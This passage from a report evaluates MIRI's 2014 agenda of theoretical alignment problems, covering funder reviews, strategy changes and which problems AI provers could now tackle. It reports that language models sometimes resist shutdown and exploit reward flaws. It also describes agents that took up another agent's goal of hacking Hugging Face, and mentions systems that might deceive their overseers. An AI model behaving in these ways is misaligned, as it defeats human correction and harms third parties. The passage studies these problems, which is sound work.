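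**Informed oversight is open.** Taylor and colleagues wanted a way to accurately assess systems that might be far more capable and might try to deceive their overseers. Criticism and debate make people's judgements more accurate in experiments, but most of the systems tested aren't trying to deceive anyone. A theorem supports prover-estimator debate, but it covers only stable arguments. A system's written reasoning also becomes less reliable when training penalizes what it reveals.

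## What the record says about the research programme

An entry can stay open because it is too hard, badly posed or little studied, and its grade doesn't show which. Scott Garrabrant, a leading figure in MIRI's theoretical work from 2017, estimated that over about a decade the institute had averaged around four agent foundations researchers whose work outsiders could follow. That is about 40 researcher-years, or fewer than three for each of the fifteen entries on the 2014 list. An open grade is therefore only weak evidence that a problem is too hard.

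Logical induction contributed to the better grades of three entries, so those entries aren't three independent successes. Answering a research question also doesn't by itself make AI safer.

### Why MIRI chose these problems

Soares and Fallenstein said they chose the problems because they considered them tractable, uncrowded, focused on alignment, and unsafe to delegate to AI systems.

MIRI's researchers used "tractable" to mean concrete enough for immediate progress. They were less sure that anyone could fully solve the problems. This was a good forecast. Most of the early progress came on problems where the relevant mathematics already existed. Gaifman had defined coherent probabilities for logical sentences in 1964, and Löb's theorem showed exactly what an agent couldn't prove about itself. Corrigibility had no similar starting point, so researchers began with toy versions such as the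 shutdown button.

Few people worked on the theoretical problems in 2014, and few do now. Soares and Fallenstein left out program verification because many people already worked on it. The same rule would now exclude human feedback and oversight, which the large AI companies study. Researchers may have good reason to avoid the theoretical problems, but in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) hoped that some deep problems were not especially hard, only poorly suited to the usual methods. Reflective oracles support this, since they were an unusual tool for game theory but helped solve the grain-of-truth problem.

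The case for "focused" is weaker. Soares and Fallenstein admitted that decision theory and logical uncertainty sounded like general AI theory to some people. They first wrote that progress would make aligned systems "drastically easier" to design, then changed this to "markedly easier" in the revision. *MIRI's New Technical Research Agenda*, a short summary from March 2015, lists the other three reasons but not "focused".

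MIRI also worried that its results might make AI more capable. According to Anna Salamon, a board member, its staff "tried paranoidly" to make sure logical induction wasn't dangerous before they released it. There is little sign that logical induction has made AI systems more capable or safer. Training AI to imitate people and learn from their ratings has had far more influence on real systems, but it also makes those systems more capable, so it doesn't fit the criterion well either.

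### Open Philanthropy's review

In 2016, Open Philanthropy reviewed five results that MIRI considered among its best from the previous 18 months. The reviewers included eight outside academics and four technical advisers: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Daniel Dewey, a program officer, also spent about 100 hours studying the agenda and its relevance to safety.

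Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made "relatively limited progress". It compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. One paper, on software that reasons about its own proofs, impressed its outside reviewer. The advisers generally doubted that solving the 2014 problems would be crucial for safety. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning (training large neural networks) led to world-changing AI within 20 years.

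Open Philanthropy therefore gave MIRI $500,000, having considered $1.5 million a year for two years. It gave this much partly because it wasn't confident in its verdict. Few people were qualified to assess the work, and Christiano, who had thought about such problems the longest, was the most optimistic of its advisers. Open Philanthropy also wanted to support a wider range of approaches and to recognize MIRI's early work on explaining the alignment problem.

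MIRI (2016) called the reviews "generally negative" and the criticisms reasonable, but replied that two of the papers had led directly to logical induction. Soares explained that one paper's method respected logical relationships and the other's learned statistical patterns. The simplest versions of the two methods didn't work together, and trying to combine them produced the more general result. Soares had predicted that outside reviewers probably wouldn't think much of either paper alone.

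The objection to the review's timing is fair. Logical induction was one of the five results, but MIRI hadn't written it up yet, so no outside academic assessed it. In 2017 a leading machine learning researcher reviewed it very favourably, and Open Philanthropy recommended a new grant of $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical that MIRI's research was valuable, but thought there was now a much more robust case that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable.

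The new review focused more on the quality of the work than on its relevance. The advisers' doubts about relevance have held up well, because today's leading AI systems came from deep learning. Soares had suggested that he and the advisers disagreed about how hard alignment would be without a principled understanding of AI systems, and about how much basic research could influence which kind of powerful AI was developed first. It is still unclear how hard alignment is, but MIRI's research didn't move the field away from deep learning.

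### Dewey's doubts

Dewey published his own assessment in 2017, when he led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety. He focused on the research into reliable agents, which covers eight of the 2014 entries. He agreed with MIRI that AIXI and causal decision theory were unsatisfying, and that people should be very worried about an advanced system if they had no good account of what it was doing. But he had three main doubts:

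- He knew of no case where a complete mathematical description of an ideal reasoner, such as AIXI, had helped anyone fix a real AI system or avoid a problem in one. Practical approximations might also lose the properties that made the ideal attractive.
- Few AI researchers were enthusiastic about the work. Dewey counted this against it, although he noted that few philosophers were enthusiastic about MIRI's decision theory either, and he thought that was good philosophy.
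- He thought it was more promising to train systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. Such a system wouldn't need to copy human judgement perfectly, since even a vague understanding of people is enough to know that they don't want to die.

Dewey gave a mature version of MIRI's theory about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned systems if there was little other alignment research, and about a 10% chance otherwise. He still wanted some of the work to continue because other funders and researchers were likely to neglect it. He thought MIRI was about the right size.

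Soares replied that an AI system could be worth running without a literal proof that its code is safe. He was worried about early design choices that look minor and are hard to undo. His example was how the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text, a decision from the early 1970s that still causes security flaws. He also thought AIXI was a poor test of whether theory is useful, because it mostly combined ideas that AI researchers already had. He considered the ideas of Shannon, Turing and Bayes better examples.

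Dewey was right that training on human approval would suit the AI systems people went on to build. His objection about practical use also still stands, since neither logical induction nor functional decision theory has become a standard tool for designing or repairing AI systems. But training on human approval has its own problems, such as making models better at persuading people to accept wrong answers. Soares's worry about building systems without understanding them therefore still applies.

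### MIRI changes course

According to MIRI's January 2024 strategy update, its main focus shifted from agent foundations to "engineering-heavy" alignment research from 2017 to 2020. In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) explained in general terms that MIRI was building software to test its ideas and looking for a new basis for optimization. It wanted something as widely useful as gradient descent (the standard way to train neural networks) but easier to understand and align. MIRI also continued to work on embedded agency.

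Soares said both lines of research were meant to produce deconfusion, which he described as being able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example was infinity. At ten, he was puzzled that infinity plus 8 is still infinity, as the best mathematicians of 1700 would have been. By 20, he had learned the clearer concepts that later mathematicians developed.

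MIRI kept the technical details of the new work private, so outsiders can't assess it. Soares also wrote that he had solved the original version of the tiling agents problem, which is closely tied to the Löbian obstacle, and that a paper would be out soon, "[o]r, at least, eventually". This report doesn't change any grade based on his claim, because it came without a proof that others can check.

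In 2024 MIRI made policy and public communication its main priorities. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* explains that MIRI had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful about international agreements to halt frontier AI development. Its end-of-year update said that without an international effort to suspend this development, a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction was "extremely likely". MIRI still supports some alignment research.

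These statements are about whether the research can be finished in time. They are little evidence about whether a particular problem has a solution, but they count against the original plan to develop the theory first. In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein imagined the "chagrin" of urgently needing a mature theory of corrigibility in a few decades and not having one. About a decade later, MIRI considered the need urgent.

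### Other explanations

Work on the problems may have ended before the researchers ran out of ideas. Garrabrant divides MIRI's theoretical work into three periods and describes an almost complete change of people between them, so the institute must have lost a lot of knowledge. One researcher whom MIRI used to pay has argued that when MIRI gave up hope, many people concluded that all similar research was doomed. The researcher also thinks MIRI gave too little attention to existing work in learning theory, complexity theory and control theory.

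A lack of money explains less. Open Philanthropy's support rose from $500,000 a year to $1.25 million a year in 2017, and Good Ventures describes a further two-year grant of about $1.33 million a year. In 2018 Soares wrote that MIRI could afford to pursue new directions in addition to the old ones, but MIRI made the new ones its priority.

Garrabrant also argues that the problems were always examples of one larger question: what an agent is. He says MIRI studied agents that search for proofs because it could prove things about them, never because it expected real AI to work that way. John Wentworth, who works on natural latents, agrees that a general theory of agents was in the background but thinks MIRI rarely aimed at it directly. He therefore sees MIRI's slow progress as weak evidence that such a theory is hard to find. Garrabrant thinks the slow progress should count at least as much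 as if MIRI had worked on exactly Wentworth's question for half as long, though he agrees that this isn't much.

If Garrabrant is right, grading each entry separately could miss progress on the larger question. But outsiders can't easily tell whether researchers have become less confused. In 2018 Soares acknowledged that the case for such progress rested mostly on abstract arguments, with only weak support from practical demonstrations. The March 2015 summary gave a better test, and a fair one for these entries, when it called for the research to be technical whenever possible "so that clear progress can be shown".

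A third explanation, that deep learning made the problems irrelevant, is persuasive for some of the methods, since nobody builds language models that act only on proofs in Peano Arithmetic. It is much less persuasive for the problems themselves, because language models sometimes resist shutdown, exploit flaws in their rewards and learn goals that nobody intended. Levine describes an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, after another AI agent, not a human, gave them that goal. He argues from this case that mathematicians should define "goal" and "belief" precisely enough to measure them in an AI system, which is very close to what MIRI wanted in 2014.

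### Who continues the work

Shallow Review's *Theory* gives a rough idea of the scale. It lists nine lines of theoretical safety research, with at most ten papers under each. These are the closest to MIRI's lists:

| Line of research | Papers listed | Closest MIRI entries |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 10 | Counterfactuals, naturalized induction |
| Natural abstractions | 10 | Ontology identification |
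| Other corrigibility | 9 | Corrigibility, averting instrumental incentives |
| The learning-theoretic agenda | 6 | Naturalized induction |
| Tiling agents | 4 | Vingean reflection, Löbian obstacle |

The field is small, but its ideas have spread further than one would expect from the number of papers. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a MIRI staff member called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" because many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. This was a personal opinion from someone with an obvious interest in it, but later work on embedded agents and corrigibility supports it.

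### Could AI systems do the rest?

Soares and Fallenstein thought these problems were hard to delegate safely to AI. A capable system has reason to improve its own vision, because better eyesight helps with almost any goal, but it has no similar reason to make itself easier to correct. They also thought it was risky to delegate an important task before knowing exactly what the task was. For example, if nobody understood probability, asking a system to "find good ways to revise beliefs" would be much riskier than asking for better approximations to Bayesian reasoning is now.

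Defining the task still matters. The AI agents that Chen, Wen and Kirchner used found ways to reduce deception and other known failures, but each of these failures already had a public benchmark.

Proving theorems also suits delegation, because people can state the goal exactly. Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*, describes how the company Resolution used AI agents to formalize the resolution of singularities, a major theorem in algebraic geometry. The company needed the theorem for research on how neural networks learn. A researcher and the agents first wrote a 112-page plan that closely followed existing proofs. The agents then produced about 600,000 lines for the proof assistant Lean in roughly a week, at an estimated cost of $135,000, about a quarter of Open Philanthropy's 2016 grant to MIRI.

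A proof assistant also removes much of the danger that Soares and Fallenstein described, because even a deceptive system can't easily get a false proof past a sound checker. The system could still prove the wrong statement, as in Levine's example of a tool that correctly proves something weaker than its user intended. So people need to check what a theorem says, even if they never read its proof.

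Levine's list of open problems for mathematicians, from September 2026, is a modern counterpart to the 2014 agenda. It is written for people with no experience in AI safety, and some of its problems are far more exact than MIRI's. One starts from a proof of □*P* → *P* that uses at most *k* symbols. By Löb's theorem, *P* has a proof too, and the problem is to find the smallest *F* for which

$$S \vdash_{\leq k} (\Box P \to P) \quad\text{implies}\quad S \vdash_{\leq F(k,|P|)} P$$

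where *S* is the proof system, |*P*| is the length of *P*, and the subscripts limit the number of symbols in each proof. Levine suggests beginning with a computer search for the smallest *k* at which two simple programs cooperate.

Several of MIRI's entries now contain questions of this kind, but the rest of the entry often still needs a definition:

| Entry | A question one could give to a prover | What still needs a definition |
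|---|---|---|
| Löbian obstacle | How much longer can the proof of *P* be than the proof of □*P* → *P*? | When an agent should trust a successor's actions as well as its beliefs |
| Utility indifference | In a given model of the button, does any utility function remove the incentives both to cause and to prevent a switch? | Little, once someone specifies what counts as an incentive |
| Naturalized induction | Does joint AIXI with rescaled forecasts learn environments that involve chance? | Which worlds contain a given agent |
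| Logical priors | Can a computer approximate a prior with a given list of properties? | Which properties would make a prior satisfactory |
| Informed oversight | Can an honest debater win without a stable argument? | What a system has to report about its work |
| Impact measures | Does a given penalty remove the incentive to build a subagent? | Which effects of a task are side effects |
| Logical counterfactuals | None that researchers agree on | What makes a claim about a program's impossible output true |
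| Corrigibility | Does a given agent leave its shutdown button alone? | What it means to reason as if one might be flawed |

Agents could suggest many definitions for the last column, but a proof assistant can't check whether a definition captures what people meant by the question.
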